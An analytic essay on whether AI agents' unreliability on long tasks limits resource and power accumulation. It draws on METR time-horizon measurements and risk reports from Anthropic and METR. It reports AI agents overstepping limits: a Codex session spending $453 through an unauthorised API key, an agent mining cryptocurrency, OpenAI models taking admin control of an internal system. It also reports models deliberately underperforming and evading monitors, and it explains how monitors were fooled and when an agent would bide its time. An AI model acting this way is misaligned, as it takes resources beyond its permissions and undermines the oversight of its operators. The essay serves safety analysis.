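# Agent unreliability as a temporary safety margin against resource and power accumulation by AI

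## What acquisitive strategies are and how agent reliability is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a file system or a web browser, that works through a task one action at a time. Agents complete many short tasks dependably but fail far more often on long ones. Since the 2000s, some researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable agent would have reason to gather money, computing power, access or influence because these help with almost any task. An agent that gathers them for this reason is following an acquisitive strategy. If such a strategy takes long, careful work, an agent that often fails at long tasks will probably fail at it too. The gap between what an agent can reliably do and what a harmful acquisitive strategy would require is then a safety margin, though perhaps a temporary one.

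### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These included tendencies to protect themselves and to acquire resources.

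His standard example was a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2009) pointed out in *AGI-08 Talk* that the robot wins no more games once someone switches it off, so if it acts only to win games, it has a reason to prevent that. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a text from Omohundro's website, extends the example to computing power and money. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could spend money on chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting more of both. Breaking into computers or robbing banks would serve those subgoals. The argument assumes that the robot has a goal and some skill at finding ways to achieve it, but not that it is hostile or values power for its own sake.

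The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even an agent with a very limited goal could behave this way. One built to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources after the last paperclip to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it valued.

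Bostrom, writing mainly about superintelligence, argued that the tendency to acquire resources depends on ability. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise that an intermediate aim would help. Agents that cannot easily acquire resources, or turn them into something useful, may often find that acquisition is not worth the effort. An agent that fails at most of its attempts is in a similar position. Instrumental convergence is therefore little reason to expect large-scale accumulation by weak agents, but more reason to expect it as agents improve. When an agent has not accumulated anything, either inability (it cannot) or disinclination (it does not tend to try) could be the explanation.

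### Short acquisitions and sustained accumulation

A small acquisition of compute has already occurred in ordinary software work. A developer's post on OpenAI's community forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, describes ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that the developer set to analyse a large batch of images and videos in July 2026. Each session had instructions to keep working until its share was complete. One session used up its quota under the developer's subscription. By the developer's account, it then wrote scripts that sent the work to OpenAI's pay-per-use interface, using a key from a configuration file in the working folder. It first tested whether it could reach the server, and it included an option in the scripts to use Google's Gemini instead. On July 19 the scripts made 1,917 requests to OpenAI, which cost roughly $453. None of these requests appeared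 in Codex's own request log, because the scripts ran as separate processes, and the developer discovered the spending on a billing page.

The billing records that the developer cites make the spending hard to doubt, but the sequence of events is less certain. The line numbers quoted from the session's transcript place the design of the scripts at the start and the quota notice at the end, so the notice may not have prompted the scripts. The case is also on the borderline between an acquisitive step and a benign one. An acquisitive step is a single action that gains or keeps a resource beyond what the task's instructions allow, whereas a benign step belongs to the assigned task and stays within its permissions. The developer's instructions prohibited the ChatGPT web interface but did not mention the metered one, and nobody had either forbidden or approved the spending.

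Agents can also divert resources from their tasks. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reported that a research team affiliated with Alibaba had found ROME, an agent it was building, attempting to mine cryptocurrency during training. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* quotes the team as writing that the mining drew compute away from training and that no prompt had requested it.

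Both were short acquisitions. In each, the agent took a resource already within its reach, and people could take it back once they noticed. The Codex developer, for example, stopped the processes and replaced the keys. Sustained accumulation would be much harder. For weeks or months, an agent would have to keep what it had gained while people searched for it, replace the accounts and keys they revoked, and pay for the computers it ran on. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, and a lasting rogue deployment would have to do something like this. An unauthorised purchase might take an agent ten actions, while a lasting operation could take many thousands, and the chance of success depends heavily on the number of actions.

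### Why errors compound

An agent runs in a loop. A scaffold, the software that links the model to its tools, gives the model its instructions. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses its next action based on everything so far. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes. An early mistake can spoil all the work that follows. For example, an agent that misreads a data format at step 20 may write its next hundred lines of code for the wrong format.

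The simplest model of agent reliability treats a task as a chain of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If the steps are independent and the task requires all of them, the agent completes it with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right will usually complete ten steps in a row but almost never a thousand. The hope that unreliability protects against resource and power accumulation rests on this arithmetic. But the protection can disappear quickly. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the agent complete a chain ten times as long with about the same chance of success, even though the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be barely visible on any single step.

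The formula assumes that the steps are independent, that the agent never recovers from an error, and that every step is necessary. None of these assumptions holds exactly for real agents.

The assumption that errors are independent fails when one error makes later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate on later steps in models that did not reason at length before answering, while Qwen3, in its "thinking" mode, stayed relatively stable up to the hundredth turn. This effect makes no difference in the strict version of the formula, where a single error ruins the task. It matters when recovery is possible, because the agent must then correct its mistakes while it is more likely to make new ones.

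Estimates of an agent's success on long tasks depend most on whether it is assumed to recover from its mistakes. If an agent gets 99% of steps right and also catches and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and its chance of finishing a thousand steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. There is some evidence that agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sorted failed runs by cause. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The samples are small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks. In half of its failures, o1 gave up too early. Self-correction can also do harm, since models asked to reconsider an answer sometimes replace a correct one, as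 *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes.

An agent also doesn't need every step to succeed when there is more than one way to reach its goal. The Codex scripts, for example, allowed three attempts by default and had a second supplier in reserve. For a given p, recovery and alternative routes both raise the chance of success above p^n, so calculating the safety margin from that formula alone would overstate it. Researchers also fit models of the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines whether a constant hazard rate fits the data.

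### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. Step counts are hard to compare between agents, because one agent may write in a single action what another writes in twenty. An agent's reliability is the probability that it completes a task of a given kind and length. Its time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%.

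METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues describe the original set, whose tasks took people from one second to 30 hours. They included a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script and an eight-hour job of making a financial testing tool thirty times faster. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

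These human baselines are incomplete. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set lack valid measurements and use an expert's estimate instead. The gaps are worst among the longest tasks, which would be the most informative about sustained work. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

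Next, METR has the agent attempt each task in six independent runs (the original study used eight), as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring without doing the work and re-score them where necessary. Each run then counts as a success or a failure, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for short tasks towards 0 for long ones:

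P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, while h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h divided by 4^(1/β), so the slope β determines how far it falls below the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 20 to 30 minutes. A horizon at 80% or above is a high-reliability horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

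A logistic curve of this kind assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian relaxed that assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. So progress from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

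A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

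METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and agents do worse where instructions are vague or feedback is poor. The human times used for comparison also reflect people new to a project. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A horizon measured on software problems with clear instructions and good feedback is therefore only indirect evidence about whether an agent could earn money or keep stolen access. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an acquisitive strategy that an agent could divide up in this way would need a much shorter horizon than its total length suggests.

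### The dispute

Some argue that unreliability offers protection because sustained accumulation is a long task and agents still fail at long tasks, which gives people some time to prepare. Critics respond that failure on assigned work is poor evidence about acquisition, which may need only a few steps, and that this margin disappears as agents improve. Others argue that agents failing at long tasks mostly err at random, and that random errors seldom add up to a consistent pursuit of resources. How much weight each view deserves depends on how fast high-reliability horizons are growing, how reliable an acquisitive strategy has to be, and whether agents fail on the benign steps of a task or on the acquisitive ones.

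## The case that unreliability protects for now

### The inability argument

An agent has to get a long series of actions right to keep resources for weeks against their owner's wishes. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Landmark new METR report* (2026) that one serious mistake at any point could end the operation. If anyone became suspicious, the billing records, system logs and agent's transcripts would all have to fit the same innocent explanation.

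Agents have often failed well before that point. In a pilot risk report on its Claude Opus 4 model, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, even in small software projects, where the company had tried hardest to get good performance. Some of these errors bear directly on gathering money, such as trying to receive payments at account numbers the model had made up. If accumulation takes a long run of correct actions, agents that cannot produce one cannot sustain accumulation, whatever they are inclined to do.

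This argument is appealing largely because it does not depend on what an agent wants. Researchers can test whether an agent finishes a task, but they cannot yet read its goals from its internal workings. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, acknowledged that the company did not understand its models' internal states well enough to determine a model's goals by studying it in isolation.

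The need for secrecy makes the argument stronger. An agent writing software can often recover from its mistakes, but one working against its operator may not get a second attempt, because a failure can prompt someone to investigate. Suppose that each attempt at a plan succeeds with probability s, that people notice a failed attempt with probability d, and that the agent keeps trying until one or the other happens. Its chance of succeeding before anyone notices is then

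s / (s + (1 − s)d)

Suppose an agent keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught, and each failure has an even chance of being noticed. With a 5% success rate per attempt, it succeeds before being caught about one time in ten. With a 50% success rate, it does so two times in three. Unreliability therefore gives considerable protection while success is rare, but most of that protection disappears well before agents become dependable.

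Visible failures would also reveal what an agent is inclined to do. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 were attempting complex sabotage, it would fail conspicuously often enough for the company to notice the tendency and respond. The absence of such failures is then evidence that the model is not inclined to attempt sabotage. But this inference works only while agents are bad at hiding what they do. As they get better at it, the evidence about their inclinations weakens, along with the evidence about their ability.

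The main reply is that some harm does not require a long chain of actions. Anthropic found its evidence strongly reassuring only where harm would require an agent to work reliably for a long time without detection, and less so where a single action could be enough. The Codex session that spent $453 did so with a few scripts. Unreliability is therefore a reason to doubt that an agent could hold on to resources for long, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could acquire any.

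### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The fullest statement of the inability argument is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. Each company also supplied non-public information about the models' capabilities, how its staff used and monitored them, and how quickly its work was advancing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. It assessed companies rather than individual models at release because a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

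METR sorted its evidence into means (which harmful actions agents can take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

In Wiblin's summary, an agent could take roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for could access, run more agents on it and escape casual notice. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits depend on how the company responds, so an agent that could not withstand a determined security team might still keep a deployment running at a company that never looked for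 it.

The lack of lasting rogue deployments so far is weak evidence that agents are unable to sustain one, because they may seldom have tried to accumulate power. METR found that agents facing hard tasks often overstepped their instructions to complete them or appear to, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR's conclusion about means therefore depends more on its direct tests of what agents could do.

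METR had unusually direct evidence on opportunity. One of its researchers, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. Acting in place of a model, Rein disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught Rein almost at once if they could also have read Rein's notes and brainstorming, as they can often read a model's reasoning.

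Even so, Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a misaligned agent within days, or weeks at most, because doing anything significant takes many actions. The chance of detection grows with each action, as the chance of error does. If each action independently had a 1% chance of prompting an investigation, an operation of 300 actions would have a 95% chance of prompting at least one. Even a weak monitor can therefore catch a long operation. This calculation fails if a single gap in monitoring hides the whole operation, because the chances are then no longer independent.

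METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments "to increase substantially in the coming months" and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Its assessment window closed on March 16, 2026, so by December its finding of limited robustness described models that were nearly nine months old. If METR's forecast was right, that finding can no longer be used to estimate what the newest agents are unable to do.

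METR also disclosed limits on its independence. Any company could have left the exercise without public notice until it approved the release of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment, and it wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced such decisions. However, the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

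These arrangements gave companies more chances to remove bad news than good news. They are therefore more reason to doubt the reassuring finding, that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust, than the worrying finding, that agents could plausibly start one.

Wiblin, who recorded his episode on May 15, saw the report as the end of an easier period. He argued that until 2026, people could confidently say it hardly mattered whether an AI wanted to start a rogue deployment or had an easy opportunity to do so, because AIs "were just too unreliable as independent agents". In his view, that argument no longer works well, or works only if companies take active countermeasures. While AIs are too unreliable to start a rogue deployment, a company can get by with poor monitoring and uncertainty about its models' goals. Once small rogue deployments are plausible, unreliability helps mainly by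 giving the company time to find them, which still requires the company to look for them.

Wiblin did not think agents' poor strategic judgment would protect people indefinitely either. AI companies are working hard to improve that judgment, although he was unsure whether more of the current kind of training would be enough or they would need new methods.

### How Anthropic's claim narrowed

In several reports, Anthropic has cited its models' limited reliability to support judgments that risk is low, and this claim became narrower as the models improved. The reports are about sabotage, in which an AI uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. Two of the routes they assess are close to accumulating resources or power. In one, a model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, and in the other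 it sets up a persistent rogue deployment inside the company.

The 2025 report on Opus 4 contained the broadest claim. "Weak Reliability on Highly Complex Tasks" was the first of three claims on which Anthropic based its judgment that the risk was very low but not completely negligible.

By February 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "highly capable, though not fully reliable" at many tasks that would take a specialist hours. The model still made basic errors, such as miscalculating dates and accidentally deleting files, which Anthropic treated as indirect evidence that it was not dependable enough to hide a secret goal across many tests and monitored conversations. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was limited in "its ability to implement complex long-term plans" and to reason out of sight. Together, it argued, these limitations made ambitious harmful action very difficult while the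 company's safeguards were in place. It again judged the overall risk to be "very low but not negligible".

The evidence for those limits was already thin. Opus 4.6 had reached the ceiling on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomous research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. They thought it persistently struggled to manage week-long tasks with the usual ambiguities. Anthropic called its case for ruling out that level of autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model". In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR also noted that Anthropic's judgment on automated research depended heavily on those 16 answers.

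In a separate review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is reassuring, but it isn't specifically evidence that the model is unable to cause serious harm, since a capable model with no inclination to cause harm would produce the same record.

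Anthropic largely gave up the general claim in April, when it assessed a considerably stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company accepted that this model might be capable of every task the harmful routes involve, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. It therefore generally stopped relying on limits to the model's abilities "other than those related to covert activity and reliability". It kept the part of the inability argument that depends on secrecy, which is that an agent that can succeed by trial and error may still fail when it has to succeed unnoticed and without practice.

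Anthropic supported this with tests such as SHADE-Arena, in which a model must complete both an ordinary task and a hidden harmful one without a monitor noticing. On runs with long written reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. When researchers told it to attempt only what it was confident of concealing, it tried only one task and succeeded on about 35% of its attempts. An agent that picks its opportunities well leaves fewer failures for people to notice, so such selectivity would weaken the protection faster than a general improvement in skill would. But the same instruction lowered the model's success rate on a second test, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not reliably judge when to act. Anthropic rated the overall risk very low, though higher than for previous models.

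A model could fail any of these tests on purpose. Anthropic's answer to this objection in 2025 was persuasive for ordinary tasks. It had trained Opus 4 hard to perform well on them, and people would use a model less and give it less access if it pretended to be unreliable. Opus 4 also fitted a gradual trend across earlier models. To fake that trend, models would have had to jump quickly from real unreliability to high reliability while convincingly imitating the old weaknesses.

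The answer is weaker for tests of concealment, because a model with something to hide would have an obvious reason to do badly on them. Anthropic thought deliberate failure was unlikely for Mythos Preview but could not rule it out. In one research test, the model deliberately chose a worse result to look less suspicious.

As of August 2026, the central claim in Anthropic's risk report was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without being detected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) thought this was probably true for now, but questioned the evidence because most of it came from evaluations that a model with such capabilities might recognise as tests. He noted that, as Anthropic acknowledged, many of the report's other claims would fail if this one were false. He also doubted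 that the company would notice trouble as readily as it assumed. In one evaluation, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The models had not needed to hide any of this, because nobody was looking closely enough, and Anthropic discovered it only in a later review.

General tests of ability had become less informative as well. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident than before in one of its assessments of Model 2, an internal model, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability. The passage appears to concern automated research more than sabotage, but assessing either one depends on knowing what a model cannot do.

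In its later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low instead of very low. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations were disclosed. Anthropic had become less sure of what its models would do, though it had not measured a sudden gain in their reliability. The models' inability to act reliably was supposed to make that kind of uncertainty harmless.

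### The cost of failure

The economic version of the argument could last longer than METR's, because it depends on what people will pay for rather than on how well companies guard their systems. Under the constant hazard rate that Toby Ord examined, an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a t-hour task with probability 0.5^(t/h), so it needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average. A person's pay rises in proportion to the length of the task, while the agent's cost per success rises exponentially, so beyond some length hiring the person is cheaper.

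Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that a hazard rate that falls during a task may fit about as well as Ord's model. The probability of success is then 0.5^((t/h)^κ), where t is the task's length and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. When κ is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has lasted, so it has a better chance of completing long tasks than under Ord's model. Hamilton estimated κ at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

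The table below uses a κ of 0.7. It assumes that an agent takes 80 actions for each hour the task would take a person, at 22 cents an action. It also assumes that a person earning $150 an hour checks every attempt, and that each check takes a fifth of the time a person would need to do the task. The week-long task would take a person 40 hours and cost $6,000, and the month-long plan would take 160 hours.

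| 50% horizon | Chance of completing a week-long task | Cost per success, with checking | Chance of completing a month-long plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 5% | $37,200 | 0.04% |
| 10 hours | 16% | $11,900 | 0.8% |
| 20 hours | 32% | $5,900 | 5% |
| 40 hours | 50% | $3,800 | 16% |
| 80 hours | 65% | $2,900 | 32% |
| 160 hours | 77% | $2,500 | 50% |

Cheaper computing would do little to change this. With a five-hour horizon, checking would cost about $23,000 per successful week-long task even if the computing were free. Employers would do better to divide long jobs into short pieces. With a 40-hour horizon, an 80-hour job costs about $11,700 in one piece but only about $5,000 as eight ten-hour pieces, before the cost of coordinating them. Each piece also ends with a human check. Ordinary cost-cutting would therefore keep long unattended runs rare, giving agents few opportunities to build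 up resources unobserved. If the 50% horizon was five hours in February 2026 and doubled every seven months, agents would not have an even chance of completing a month-long plan until January 2029.

Continual learning, an AI system's ability to keep learning from experience while it works, could end this protection early. A person on a long project remembers which approaches failed and gets better at the work, so the risk of failure falls. Current models do not update themselves in this way during a task.

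Hamilton saw no sign that κ was lower in larger models, although the data covered few models and the estimates were uncertain. If κ fell to the human value, an agent with a five-hour horizon would complete a month-long plan about 8% of the time instead of 0.04%. The agent would still usually fail, but its success rate would be about two hundred times higher without any increase in its 50% horizon.

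The dates in this argument are in doubt even without continual learning. By Wiblin's account, the most capable models that METR examined in February and March 2026 completed almost all of its software tasks, including some that take people 10 or 20 hours. If the projection started from a 20-hour horizon instead of a five-hour one, agents would have an even chance of completing a month-long plan by late 2027, 14 months earlier. Faster doubling would make that date earlier still, while shorter horizons on messier work would make it later.

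A more basic reply is that the costs fall on whoever pays for computing and checking. An agent running on someone else's compute pays for neither, so it can fail repeatedly as long as nobody notices. If it had a 40-hour horizon, it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts at a month-long plan. It could also avoid long tasks and earn money from short ones. On the table's assumptions, an agent with a five-hour horizon would spend about $176 on computing for each successful five-hour job, for which a person would charge $750.

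That calculation leaves out finding customers, winning their trust and collecting payment, which may be the harder part of the business. Wiblin describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs.

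## The case that unreliability is poor evidence of safety

Claude Opus 4.7's failure to earn anything from its $5,000 is evidence about its ability, but not about what it would do unprompted if it had a better chance of success. Critics of the inability argument think this distinction is very important. A weak agent's record looks much like a restrained agent's, and an agent that holds back may do so only because it expects to fail. Some agents also take resources because they are failing at their task, so unreliability can cause acquisition as well as limit it.

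### Inability can hide an inclination

Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its new agent is inclined to accumulate resources, meaning that it would gather them for later use if it could. The company watches the agent for six months and sees no accumulation. An agent without the inclination would always produce this result. An agent with the inclination would visibly succeed with some probability v, so it would produce a quiet six months with probability 1 − v. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the company's revised estimate:

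0.2(1 − v) / (0.2(1 − v) + 0.8)

If the agent is so unreliable that v is 2%, the estimate falls from 20% to 19.7%. If it is capable enough that v is 80%, the estimate falls to 4.8%. The starting figure of 20% is arbitrary, but with any other starting figure, the odds that the agent is inclined to accumulate would still fall by 2% for the unreliable agent and by 80% for the capable one.

So while the agent is weak, the company learns almost nothing about whether the agent is inclined to accumulate resources and power. The company would learn much more by watching a capable agent, but by then an agent with that inclination would be likely to succeed.

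A longer clean record adds less evidence of safety than one might expect, because an agent's failures often have a common cause. If an agent inclined to accumulate resources or power had a hundred opportunities, each with an independent 2% chance of visible success, a clean record would lower the estimated probability of that inclination to 3.2%. But an agent that cannot open an account to receive payments will fail at every scheme that needs one, and a hundred such failures are hardly more informative than one.

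### Botched attempts

This calculation leaves out failures. An agent that succeeds at 2% of its attempts fails at the rest, and failures leave traces, such as a rejected payment, an unexplained cloud job or a plan written out in the agent's reasoning. Anthropic used this point when it argued that Opus 4 would have failed conspicuously at complex sabotage. The point is also the best reply to the worry about hidden inclinations.

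Suppose an agent inclined to accumulate resources or power would make one serious attempt during the six months, and people notice half of all failed attempts. Seeing neither a success nor a failure then lowers the estimated probability that the agent has this inclination from 20% to 10.9%. The estimate falls to 2.4% if people notice 90% of failures, but only to 18.1% if they notice 10%. When people notice most failures, seeing no failed attempts by an unreliable agent can therefore be more reassuring than seeing no successful attempts by a skilled one.

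There is good evidence that agents in early 2026 were clumsy enough for this reply to have some force. METR found that agents trying to get past monitors made obvious mistakes, according to Wiblin's account for 80,000 Hours. They encoded suspicious commands, which made them stand out more, gave incoherent justifications, and checked on their own sabotage in ways that drew a monitor's attention. Models often tried to hide text from AI monitors by writing it in Base64, a common encoding that the monitors could read just as easily. David Rein compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were effective. Agents like these would probably have left evidence if they had often tried to accumulate power.

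METR nevertheless knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Anthropic has found frontier models taking harmful actions in artificial scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder, although it has since reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. Researchers design these scenarios to bring out bad behaviour, so the results are weak evidence of how often agents would do the same in ordinary work.

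METR's statement is more reassuring the more carefully people were looking. Anthropic later explained that the review in which it found three break-ins had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. The company did not find it until August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, first filtering them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then having Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

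That is a large amount of negative evidence, and it should lower estimates of how often Anthropic's models have made crude attempts at harm over the internet. It is weaker evidence about whether an agent quietly took computing power inside the company, because the first pass was designed to find something else. A model's reasoning can also mislead an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested a newer kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed one of the four incidents, because that reasoning led it to conclude that the target was simulated.

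A case at OpenAI is more damaging to the reply. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They used the system to pass messages and coordinate, and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI did not know until the activity caused a crash in early July 2026. METR made its statement before that discovery. Models at one of the best-resourced AI companies could therefore gain and use unauthorised access for weeks without anyone noticing, so an absence of known attempts there would have been little evidence that there were none.

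The botched-attempts reply is therefore right in principle, but it works better for large, crude attempts inside a company that reads its agents' transcripts than for small acquisitions in systems that nobody monitors, where it works poorly.

### Restraint that depends on expected failure

The reply also assumes that an agent inclined to accumulate resources or power would try to. An agent that could judge its own chances might not try if it expected to fail, just as a person who wanted to rob a bank would probably stay at home if they expected to be arrested at the door.

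The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has analysed when an AI would have reason to seek power, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He sorts the conditions into three groups:

- **Agency.** The AI has to be able to search over plans and choose between them, and its behaviour has to follow from that planning. It has to stick to a plan for long enough to carry it out, and seeking power has to be among the plans it considers.
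- **Motivation.** The AI has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentives.** Seeking power has to be better, by the AI's own standards, than its best alternative.

Carlsmith thinks people often neglect incentives. Instrumental convergence gives an agent some reason to want power, but that reason has to outweigh everything else the agent cares about. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how much she likes her present life, how much she wants money she would have to spend on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears being caught.

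A simple inequality captures the role of reliability. Let w be the value to the agent of carrying on as normal, s the value of success after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, and f the value of failure. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and prefers success to failure, trying is worthwhile when

p > (w − f) / (s − f)

Suppose two agents value carrying on as normal at 0 and successfully seizing resources at 10. The first values a failed attempt at −1, so it will try once its chance of success passes 9%. The second values a failed attempt at −40, so it will wait until its chance passes 80%. Both behave well when the chance is 5% and try to seize resources when it is 90%, although neither agent's values have changed.

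This possibility greatly weakens the botched-attempts reply. Suppose half of all inclined agents would wait for better odds. Even if people notice 90% of failed attempts, seeing none lowers the estimate only from 20% to about 12%, compared with 2.4% if no inclined agent would wait. If every inclined agent would wait, the estimate stays at 20%.

The argument assumes that the agent thinks of acquisition as an option, estimates its chance of success with some accuracy, and lets that estimate decide what it does. It also assumes that the agent cares about what happens after its current task. Carlsmith believes that existing agents already meet many of the agency and motivation conditions. He expects later agents to come closer still, because companies want agents that can carry out a week-long coding project or run a business, which requires planning and persistence. He is less sure how far into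 the future agents will care about outcomes, since many useful tasks are short. An agent with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to break into extra computers and use them.

For current models, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that agents can accurately estimate their chances of success. Agents that can barely tell a good covert strategy from a bad one would probably misjudge those chances, and some would try too early and get caught. Anthropic likewise concluded that Mythos Preview could not reliably judge when to act. Strategic patience is therefore a poor explanation for most of the restraint observed so far, though it could become a better one as models' judgment improves.

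Training might produce similar behaviour without any such calculation. If an agent loses reward when its attempts to take extra resources fail, and gains reward when they succeed, it may learn to hold back only in situations where it used to fail. Its good record in those situations would then come from its old limitations.

Greater reliability removes more than one obstacle to power-seeking in Carlsmith's framework. It strengthens an agent's incentive to seek power by making success more likely. It also helps the agent meet one of the conditions for agency, the ability to stay with a plan, because an agent that can work on an ordinary project for a week is better able to pursue an unauthorised plan for that long. Developers cannot easily improve one kind of persistence without the other.

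However, restraint doesn't have to fade as agents improve. If an agent dislikes the means so much that it would rather carry on as normal than succeed by using them, no chance of success will tempt it. Alignment training aims to produce such an agent. But while its chance of success is 5%, it behaves just like the two agents in the example, so its behaviour at that stage cannot show whether the training worked.

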